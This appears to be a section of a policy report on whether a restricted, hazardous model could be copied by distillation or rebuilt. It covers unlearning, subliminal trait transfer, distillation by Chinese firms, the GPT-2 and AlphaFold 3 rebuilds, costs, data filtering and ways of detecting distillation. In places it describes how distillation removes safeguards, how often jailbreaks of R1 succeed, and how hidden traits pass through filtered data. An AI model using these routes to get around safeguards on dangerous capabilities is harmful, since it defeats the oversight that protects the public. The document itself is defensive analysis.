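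A student can also learn a lot from very few examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, or from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. Making it continue reasoning when it would have stopped early raised the score to 56.7, close to the teacher's 60.0. Only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the training set were correct, so the student must have learned mainly how to approach problems.

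A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so most of the knowledge was presumably in Qwen already. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise concludes that base models have considerable potential for reasoning before anyone trains them for it. Much of the change since 2023 probably came from better base models and from new teachers that wrote out their reasoning instead of giving only an answer. The teacher's quality also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other 32-billion-weight students, each trained on 17,000 examples. The one that learned from R1 scored 63.3 on AIME, while the one that learned from QwQ, a weaker reasoning model, scored 43.3.

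A single score on such a short test is unreliable, since each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested R1's 14-billion-weight student on the same problems repeatedly and got scores from 56.7 to 80.0. The scores averaged about 70, which agrees with DeepSeek's figure. The differences between R1's larger students may therefore mean little, but the gap between the students and GPT-4o is far too wide to be chance.

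Further training can also raise a student's score after its release. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists models that other groups made by training R1's students further. In one case this raised the 32-billion-weight student's AIME score from 72.6 to 79.7, level with R1, and in another it raised the smallest student's from 28.9 to 43.1. A hub that tested a student of L once and found it harmless would have learned little about what that student's descendants could do.

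### What the student does not receive

Small students gain skill more readily than knowledge. R1's 1.5-billion-weight student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but 16 points lower on the science questions, where guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent. A competition problem contains most of what a solver needs, but a question about organic chemistry requires facts, and a model with 1.5 billion weights has less room to store them. If L's ability to break into networks depends on knowing thousands of specific software flaws, a very small student may learn L's approach but too few of the flaws to use it.

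Even the largest student models trailed R1 on all three tests. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but expects progress beyond the current frontier to still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Distillation can fail to pass on some abilities because the teacher model never shows them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then suppressed its Korean with standard "unlearning" methods. Such methods are shallow, and a little fine-tuning on Korean text quickly restored the ability. But when the researchers distilled the suppressed model into a new network with random starting weights, the new model kept the English and relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. They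 got similar results with a model that could add and subtract but had unlearned how to multiply and divide.

How quickly a model learned Korean depended on its starting weights. Lee and colleagues also trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of a model that knew only English. It then behaved almost identically to the English-only model but relearned Korean far faster, because the ability was still in its weights. A random network trained on the same outputs had no Korean ability in its weights to recover.

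The defused version of L still has L's weights and might regain the break-in ability. If its makers distilled it into a fresh network, the result would probably be safer, and a lineage list would no longer block it. However, training a new network takes far more computation than suppressing an ability in an old one. Lee and colleagues found a compromise that requires less computation than full retraining. They damage the suppressed model's weights with random noise, then repair the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. But most of these experiments used very small models and skills that were easy to separate, and breaking into networks is much harder to separate from ordinary programming than Korean is from English.

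### When the teacher refuses

Suppose that L's laboratory had kept L on its own servers and trained it to refuse requests for help with break-ins. A student trained on L's other answers might still gain some of that ability, even though its training data would contain no break-ins. L would still have its full ability and would use much of the same skill to repair a program or configure a server, so the student could learn from those answers. The student's starting weights may also contain related knowledge. Researchers have found that other models can gain some hazardous ability from the outputs of a safeguarded model. Lee and colleagues' experiments with Korean suggest that a student doesn't gain an ability that is absent from its teacher's answers, but their teachers had unlearned the skill, whereas L would only refuse to use it.

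Refusals are easier to lose, because a student model learns to refuse from examples of refusing, and the developer who assembles the training data decides whether to include any. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The post includes no measurements, but this mechanism makes the claim plausible, especially for safeguards outside the model. When DeepSeek tried to trick R1 into giving unsafe answers, it succeeded 85.9 percent of the time with R1 alone and 4.3 percent after adding a separate risk-control system. Training on R1's answers cannot copy that system, because it is not part of R1.

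### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can sometimes acquire a trait that isn't visible in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

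*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments this worked only if teacher and student shared a base model. Their explanation was that when a student with the same starting weights is trained on any of the teacher's outputs, its weights tend to move in the direction the teacher's had moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also holds that the shared start is necessary. It argues that a teacher's love of cats changes the numbers it generates in an essentially arbitrary way, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure will pick up the preference from them.

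Researchers have since disputed how robust the effect is and how far it reaches. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. It also usually faded when the instructions given with the test question differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while updating all the weights, and found that it passes between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures.

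Preferences pass between different models much more weakly when the student learns from text. Tang and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small research models, to compare students whose teachers had a favourite animal with control students whose teachers had none. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97 percent of runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19 percent of runs, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a model of another design, it happened in 14 percent of runs, with a typical gain of 2.5 points.

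Shared starting weights gave no consistent advantage to students that learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of that transfer came through animal names in those probabilities. The teacher's list of probable next words may include "bear" even when the text contains no animals, and removing the animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the effect.

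These results mean that filtering out every dangerous answer from a restricted model does not guarantee that the remaining answers are neutral. The risk is greatest when the student starts from the same base model as its teacher. If L is a fine-tuned version of a harmless base, a developer could train that base on L's harmless answers. The resulting student would not inherit the weight changes that made L dangerous, so a lineage list would leave it out, even though it is the kind of student most likely to pick up L's hidden traits. So far the evidence mostly concerns preferences for animals, trees and colours, which are far simpler to pass on than the ability to break into a network.

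### Distillation on an industrial scale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies concentrated on coding, using software tools and long multi-step tasks, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly by the time of publication.

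Anthropic says DeepSeek also used some of these exchanges to have Claude grade other answers against a list of criteria, rather than write answers to imitate. A developer could use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from Claude's judgement while writing all of its own text.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of the exchanges' total would be orders of magnitude larger than that. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the three companies' shares were far from equal. If the average exchange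 was the same length for each company, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1 billion to 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 data, while MiniMax's would contain more than 100 billion. Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own services, so the real totals may be higher.

In September 2026 the US government also publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Many of the projects were open and modest in size. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training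 examples in two languages for a 72-billion-weight Qwen model.

### How much difference it makes

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its account being believed.

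More recent reporting suggests that losing access to American models does slow Chinese developers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. In the same week, however, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times that size.

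CNAS believes that distillation benefits the companies that use it, since they would be unlikely to invest so much in it otherwise in such a competitive market. But it says outsiders cannot measure the gain. The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the developer's own training data, and the distilled data are scattered across several American companies. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By the time anyone had the results, developers might be using American models in different ways.

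Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but so could companies choosing to spend limited resources on the skills that earn money. The controlled results for R1's students and s1 show that distillation can add a great deal to an open model. A large effect at these companies is therefore plausible, but those results don't show how large it was.

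Lambert, whose token estimate CNAS uses, objects to the phrase "distillation attack". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert argues that some Chinese companies are abusing access to American models and that people should call this abuse or jailbreaking. Distillation itself is standard practice across the industry. The Allen Institute's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models, and when Elon Musk was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Lambert fears that the phrase will lead lawmakers to restrict ordinary research along with the abuse.

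Lambert also doubts that anyone can say clearly which models count as distilled. A developer might use GPT to produce examples for a small model that converts PDF files into clean text, use that model to process a huge collection of documents, and then train a third model from scratch on the result. GPT contributed to the third model but generated none of the text it was trained on. A developer may also distil a model by accident. DeepSeek states that it trained the base model behind R1 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages turned out to contain large numbers of answers generated by OpenAI's models.

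## Can a restricted model be rebuilt from public data and code?

Developers who cannot or do not want to distil a model can try to rebuild it independently. OpenLLaMA, part of one of the test pairs for comparing weights, was built this way. Two other cases are more useful for judging a blocklist, because the owner was withholding part of the original when outsiders began rebuilding it. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Google DeepMind published the biology model AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code.

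### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights, along with its code and training data. The company feared misuse such as fake news stories, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). It first released smaller versions, with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August (OpenAI, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*), then the full model on 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

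Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size that spring. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimates that this took 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 in cloud fees. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's, for free through a research programme.

The result was much weaker than GPT-2. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average text loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. With OpenAI's help, Leahy obtained these figures, published in *Addendum*:

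| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that the model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already released, but he decided not to publish it. One reason was that someone might save computation by using it as the starting point for a better model.

Two master's students at Brown University came much closer later that year. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and kept most of its settings. For training data they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had done. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Their model's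 perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most test datasets, and they published its weights before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and acknowledged that motivated people can replicate a language model whether or not its developer releases it. Withholding the model had delayed public access to a similar one by roughly six months. A file or lineage list that named GPT-2 would have missed the Brown students' model.

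### What the same quality costs in 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours. At the 2019 price of $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. Nanochat is a free training program by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. Its leaderboard records how quickly people can match GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure from 22 tests, using a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

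In January 2026 Karpathy passed that score after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By 9 March the training time was down to 1.80 hours, which at the same rental rate costs about $43, a thousandth of the original cost.

Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* credits better chips, software, algorithms and data. Data alone made a large difference. Karpathy had tried replacing the training text several times, always with worse results, until another user suggested Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset. Switching to it was the main change in a run that cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. An AI system that ran its own experiments on a smaller model then brought the time down to 1.80 hours. In a similar contest, the nanogpt speedrun, METR (2026) counted four recent improvements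 credited to AI agents by April.

### AlphaFold 3 and its open counterparts

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they bind to DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. When Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website that barred commercial work. The companies released the code for non-commercial use that November and gave academics the weights on request. These limits mainly protected their drug discovery business. Outsiders rebuilt this advanced model from its published description, but the case is not evidence that the model they rebuilt was hazardous.

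The company Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, MIT researchers released Boltz-1 in November, and the Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix in January 2025. All three could draw on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out over decades.

The first rebuilds of AlphaFold 3 came close to its accuracy. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* found that AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 differed by less than the margin of error in predicting how proteins bind to one another and to small molecules. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate on average, probably because its developers had extra distilled data on RNA and DNA. 58 percent of its predicted structures passed a check that they were physically possible, compared with 43 percent of Boltz-1's and 27 percent of Chai-1's. Boltz-1x, a modified version of Boltz-1,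 reached 97 percent.

The gap was larger in harder cases. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR* gave each model 100 attempts at every structure and found AlphaFold 3 generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and T-cell receptors, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that in another comparison, FoldBench, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody binds its target in 47.9 percent of cases, well ahead of the other models.

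Researchers disagree about whether the next version of Boltz closed that gap. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3, while *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes it as notably better, particularly on antibodies, when tested on structures from 2024 and 2025. In February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes it as the first open model reported to outperform AlphaFold 3 across varied tests with the same training data cut-off date, scale and amount of computing per prediction. A second version, cited in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026), followed in April.

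Outsiders thus needed about six months to come close to AlphaFold 3 and 21 months to overtake it. Protenix-v1 has 368 million weights, a quarter as many as GPT-2, but models of this kind do far more arithmetic per weight, so their size is a poor guide to how much computing they need. The licences for Boltz-1 and Protenix-v1 permit commercial use, which AlphaFold 3's owners had reserved for themselves.

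### The price of a larger rebuild

A simple formula gives the approximate training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The computer uses two to multiply the weight by a value and add the result to a sum, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Alibaba trained a small Qwen model with 1.54 billion weights, about the size of GPT-2, on 18 trillion tokens. That requires 6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion operations, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

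An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used in training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. Half that rate is a reasonable assumption, because nanochat's January run averaged almost exactly half, doing 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 3.04 hours on eight chips. Karpathy paid about $24 an hour for the eight, or $3 each. The table applies these figures to the small model, to a rebuild of the fictional L (30 billion weights) on the same amount of text, and to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

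| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 billion weights, 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²³ | 93,000 | $280,000 |
| L's size, 18 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | $5.5 million |
| Very large run | 10²⁶ | 56 million | $170 million |

A group that rented 1,000 chips could train the small model in four days. The largest run would occupy 20,000 chips for nearly four months, and few organisations could arrange that discreetly. These prices cover only one successful run. A real project would also pay for staff, data, preliminary experiments, failed attempts and any further training, so rebuilding L by this route would cost at least $5.5 million.

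### How quickly the price falls

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates near the middle of that range, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a guess of about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

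The highest estimates come from tracking which model reached each level of ability with the least training compute, which is close to what someone rebuilding a model wants to know. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its 60× figure by weighting levels of ability differently, with the weights chosen by judgement. Similar comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

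If chip rental stayed at $3 an hour, the run that costs $170 million today would cost:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $85 million | $43 million | $21 million |
| 4-fold | $43 million | $11 million | $2.7 million |
| 10-fold | $17 million | $1.7 million | $170,000 |

If the price of matching a model falls tenfold a year, then in three years matching one that only a large company can afford today would cost less than a house in many cities. If the price only halves each year, it would be 125 times higher after three years, and matching the model would still take a well-funded organisation.

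The slower rates seem safer to assume for an independent rebuild. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent gain to better data, including text that other models wrote. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A rebuilder can get such savings only by distilling, though perhaps from a model other than the listed one.

Small projects may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better algorithms made training at 10¹⁶ FLOP only about 20 times as efficient. An earlier study, which didn't allow for scale, estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years. Most of the improvement at large scale came from the move to today's standard architecture and a better balance between model size and data, both of which any rebuilder can already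 use. Epoch AI converts these results to a gain of 2.23-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, but warns that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the rest is extrapolation. Nanochat's gain of 2.5-fold a year, which includes cheaper hardware, is also consistent with the slower estimates.

The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a rebuilder with a fixed budget may never catch up with the leaders. That matters less for a blocklist, because its entries concern dangers that stay the same. L's ability to break into a network is still dangerous when a newer model is better at it.

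### What a published method leaves out

A paper usually describes a model's architecture and size and outlines its training. Leahy had all of that for GPT-2, and more computing power than OpenAI, but still produced a much worse model. OpenAI's paper did not make clear how the company had changed the learning rate during training, or how it had used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Leahy also had to guess how OpenAI joined separate documents, and chose a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) because the usual one needed too much memory. Through inexperience, Leahy let some of the test data into the training data, which inflated the first scores.

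The Brown students avoided many of these problems by starting from Grover's code, whose settings already worked. Know-how that one group publishes for an innocent purpose can help another rebuild a restricted model. Nanochat now provides a tested recipe, in about 1,000 lines of code, for training a model about as capable as GPT-2. Larger models are harder to get right. Karpathy found that settings tuned on a small model did not always suit a bigger one, and each test at full size costs money.

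OpenAI also withheld its training data, but anyone could follow the same Reddit links. Few companies now rely on data this easy to collect again. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that the data supplier Surge AI alone had more than $1 billion in revenue.

Part of that money buys reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading. In a simple one, the model receives a faulty program and earns a reward if its repair passes tests. By January 2026, the trade in environments had grown enough that Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at startups and laboratories about it, according to its *AI software progress*. A paper can explain how a model learned from such tasks without including any of them.

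Suppose that L learned most of its break-in ability by practising on thousands of simulated company networks. A group that copied L's architecture and gathered similar text would get a competent language model without much of that ability, and would have to build its own simulated networks to gain the rest. A distilled student can learn from its teacher's answers without repeating the teacher's practice, as R1's students did. For abilities learned through this sort of practice, distilling L is probably a more likely route to a dangerous copy than rebuilding it.

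### Training without dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how much a dangerous ability depends on the training data. They trained several models from scratch with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could serve medicine but also help someone make a biological weapon.

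Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strong version removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The weak version differed only in the final stage, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, reducing the share removed to 4.96 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

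The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on topics related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. They had chosen the training length so that the unfiltered model would answer half the questions correctly. The filtered models did worse, and did no better than chance when the researchers scored each answer as a continuation of the text instead of showing the options. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

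They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly broke the safeguards added after training.

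A filtered model is in effect a rebuild of the original without the filtered-out data. It has the same architecture and the same amount of training, but it lacks the ability in question. This is good evidence that data can be the limiting input, at least for factual knowledge in a model of this size. The experiment did not cover larger models, practical tasks or models trained to follow instructions.

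A model can also get missing knowledge from outside its weights. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

Casper and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere. Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole field of science, but not for narrower topics or for general habits such as abusive language. One filter was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example, and they might also piece together dangerous knowledge from individually harmless documents.

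### Controls on hazardous data

Filtering depends on the developer's cooperation, and a group that wanted to rebuild a dangerous biology model would leave the filter out. Some biosecurity researchers therefore propose restricting access to the data. Archives would keep most biological data open, but would release the small part most useful for making pathogens more dangerous only after checking the requester's identity and purpose. A group denied access could not make up for the missing data with more computing power.

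One objection is that much of this material is already public. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed came from ordinary training datasets, and the texts they used for fine-tuning included published papers. Nobody can delete every copy of these. Their test with supplied passages strengthens the objection, because a model can use a public document that it never saw in training.

Supporters can reply that the controls would apply mainly to future data. Biology models learn from measurements as well as text, and new measurements require laboratories, equipment and time. The teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could use decades of measurements already in the Protein Data Bank. Without this data, a description of the architecture would have been of little use.

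Turning public documents into training data also takes work. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a hazardous collection might demand rarer expertise. Their longest fine-tuning run needed only a few H100-hours by the formula for training compute, so the data could easily cost more than the compute. But they concede that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it. Language models are also making this work easier, and the researchers used one to draw up their list of terms. The argument that data is hard to prepare is therefore convincing for unpublished measurements, but much weaker for text already on the web.

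Data controls would do less to prevent a rebuild of L, because people who defend networks need to know how attackers get in, and software companies publish flaws so that customers can fix them. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. The simulated networks on which a model like L practises may be easier to protect, because companies can keep them private. But security firms build similar networks to train their staff, and AI agents that write software well could help a rebuilder make new ones.

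## Can a model's behaviour show which model it was distilled from?

A model's behaviour can sometimes show which model it was distilled from, especially if an investigator already suspects the right teacher. Weight tests can miss a distilled student, so investigators can instead look for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in the model's outputs that helps them infer its origin.

A student model may pick up visible habits of style from its teacher, but these are weak evidence of its origin because a teacher's style changes with the instructions it receives. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, counted such habits in several models' answers to mathematics problems, using 200 answers from each model. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, and a preview version of Alibaba's QwQ used the phrase "I've got this problem"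 in 35. Questioning a model about its origins works no better. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, tried a method that tricks models into revealing their teacher's identity, but the method identified none of nine students of DeepSeek's R1.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues, from two Californian universities and OpenAI, start with a list of candidate teachers. They give every candidate the same public mathematics problems, collect the answers, and measure how well the student predicts them. Their measure is the average text loss per token, which is lower for better predictions. They do not need to know which questions the student's developer asked.

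A low loss can mislead, because some models write text that almost any model finds easy to predict. The researchers therefore measure the same loss in a reference model, ideally the student as it was before the suspected distillation. A candidate T's score for an answer y is

score = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ_R is the reference's loss and ℓ_S is the student's. Averaged over all of T's answers, the score shows how much better the student has become at predicting T.

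Some invented figures show why the subtraction matters. Suppose the student's loss is 0.90 on candidate A's answers and 0.70 on candidate B's, while the reference's losses are 1.20 and 0.80. A is the more likely teacher, because the student has improved on the reference by 0.30 on A's answers and by only 0.10 on B's. The student's losses alone would point to B, whose answers were already easy for the reference to predict.

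To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled three teachers into four small open models, each time using about 1,000 answers from one of two problem sets. They kept the 19 of the 24 resulting students that had become better at mathematics. They tested each student on the problem set it had not trained on, with four candidates for its teacher, so guessing would be right for about five of the 19 students.

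| Method | Llama 3.3 70B's students (7) | Qwen3 8B's students (6) | GPT-OSS 120B's students (6) | Teachers found, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with a reference | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Student's loss alone | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Word sequences shared with the teacher | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Similarity of meaning to the teacher's answers | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Using the student's loss alone identified the teacher less often than guessing. With a reference, the method still identified every teacher when the researchers used programming tasks instead of mathematics. It was less accurate when the developer's instructions had changed the teacher's style. With one elaborate template for mathematical answers, it identified the teacher of two students in four, or three in four after the researchers showed each candidate some of the student's answers as examples.

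They also tested the method on seven models that other people had distilled from R1: DeepSeek's own six students and s1.1, a later version of the model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven, although nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly how the company trained its six students.

### Was there a teacher at all?

Some candidate always ranks first, even if the true teacher is not on the list. To decide whether the top candidate is a real teacher, Rawat and colleagues look at its margin, the difference between its average score and the runner-up's. A true teacher should have a large margin.

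They compare the margin with a threshold set on students whose teachers they know. A threshold of zero would be too easy to pass, because with about 200 problems even a trivial margin can be statistically significant. The test statistic is

t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

Here δ is the margin, τ the threshold, N the number of problems, and s the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference between the two candidates' scores. In the invented example the margin is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.067, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 200 problems, t is about 3.8, which would occur by chance roughly once in 10,000 times. The researchers multiply that probability by the number of rival candidates because they picked the winner after seeing the scores. They call a model distilled only if the result is below 0.05 on both sets of problems and both sets give the same teacher.

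This test is harder to pass than picking the best candidate. It confirmed the teacher for 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning but only one of the seven that learned from Llama. Among the seven real models, it confirmed R1 as the teacher for six, but not for s1.1, whose margin was too small on one set of problems.

False alarms depended on how the researchers set the threshold. When they removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly picked out another candidate in none of the 19 cases if they had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in five if they had used only students of different teachers. The margin varies a good deal between teachers, and a threshold fitted to the 19 students was right in only 15 of 28 cases when the researchers applied it unchanged to the real models. A blocklist keeper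 with a copy of L could avoid this problem by distilling a few students from L and setting the threshold on them.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the trials included only distilled models. Even the negative cases had teachers, which were missing from the list. Most models uploaded to a hub would not have been distilled from L, and the trials do not show how often the test would wrongly flag them as L's students.

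### What the test takes for granted

The method assumes that the developer used answers from a single teacher in the last stage of training, but many developers use several teachers at several stages. Rawat and colleagues also leave open what happens when one model writes the training text and another rewrites it. The test might then identify either model or neither.

The tester needs the probabilities that the student and the reference assign to a given text. A hub can compute these for any model whose files it hosts, but a company that serves a student from its own computers may return only text. The tester also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers scored R1's final answers without the reasoning, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Many closed models now show users only a summary of their reasoning. Their owners have the full reasoning,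 but a student trained on summaries may not have become much better at predicting it.

The researchers found another clue for one of these models, OpenAI's o1. Its text contains unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as typographic bullets. They measured how much better a model predicts o1's text with those characters left in than with plain codes in their place. Four students they had trained on o1's answers showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073, while the largest gap among nine models with no known link to o1 was 0.037. R1's gap was 0.937. That fits with R1 having learned from o1's text, but it would not show whether DeepSeek collected the text deliberately or, as the company says of its base model, picked up OpenAI's answers from web pages. Rawat and colleagues used only 100 problems for this test and treat it as a cue, not as proof.

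The candidates may also have learned from one another. For QwQ-32B, with its own preview version as the reference, the strongest candidate was R1, which is plausible because R1 came out between the two. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the strongest candidates were R1 and the QwQ preview, but both may have learned from o1, an OpenAI model that is itself a likely teacher for GPT-OSS. If L's answers had spread through several generations of students in this way, the test might identify one of the students instead of L.

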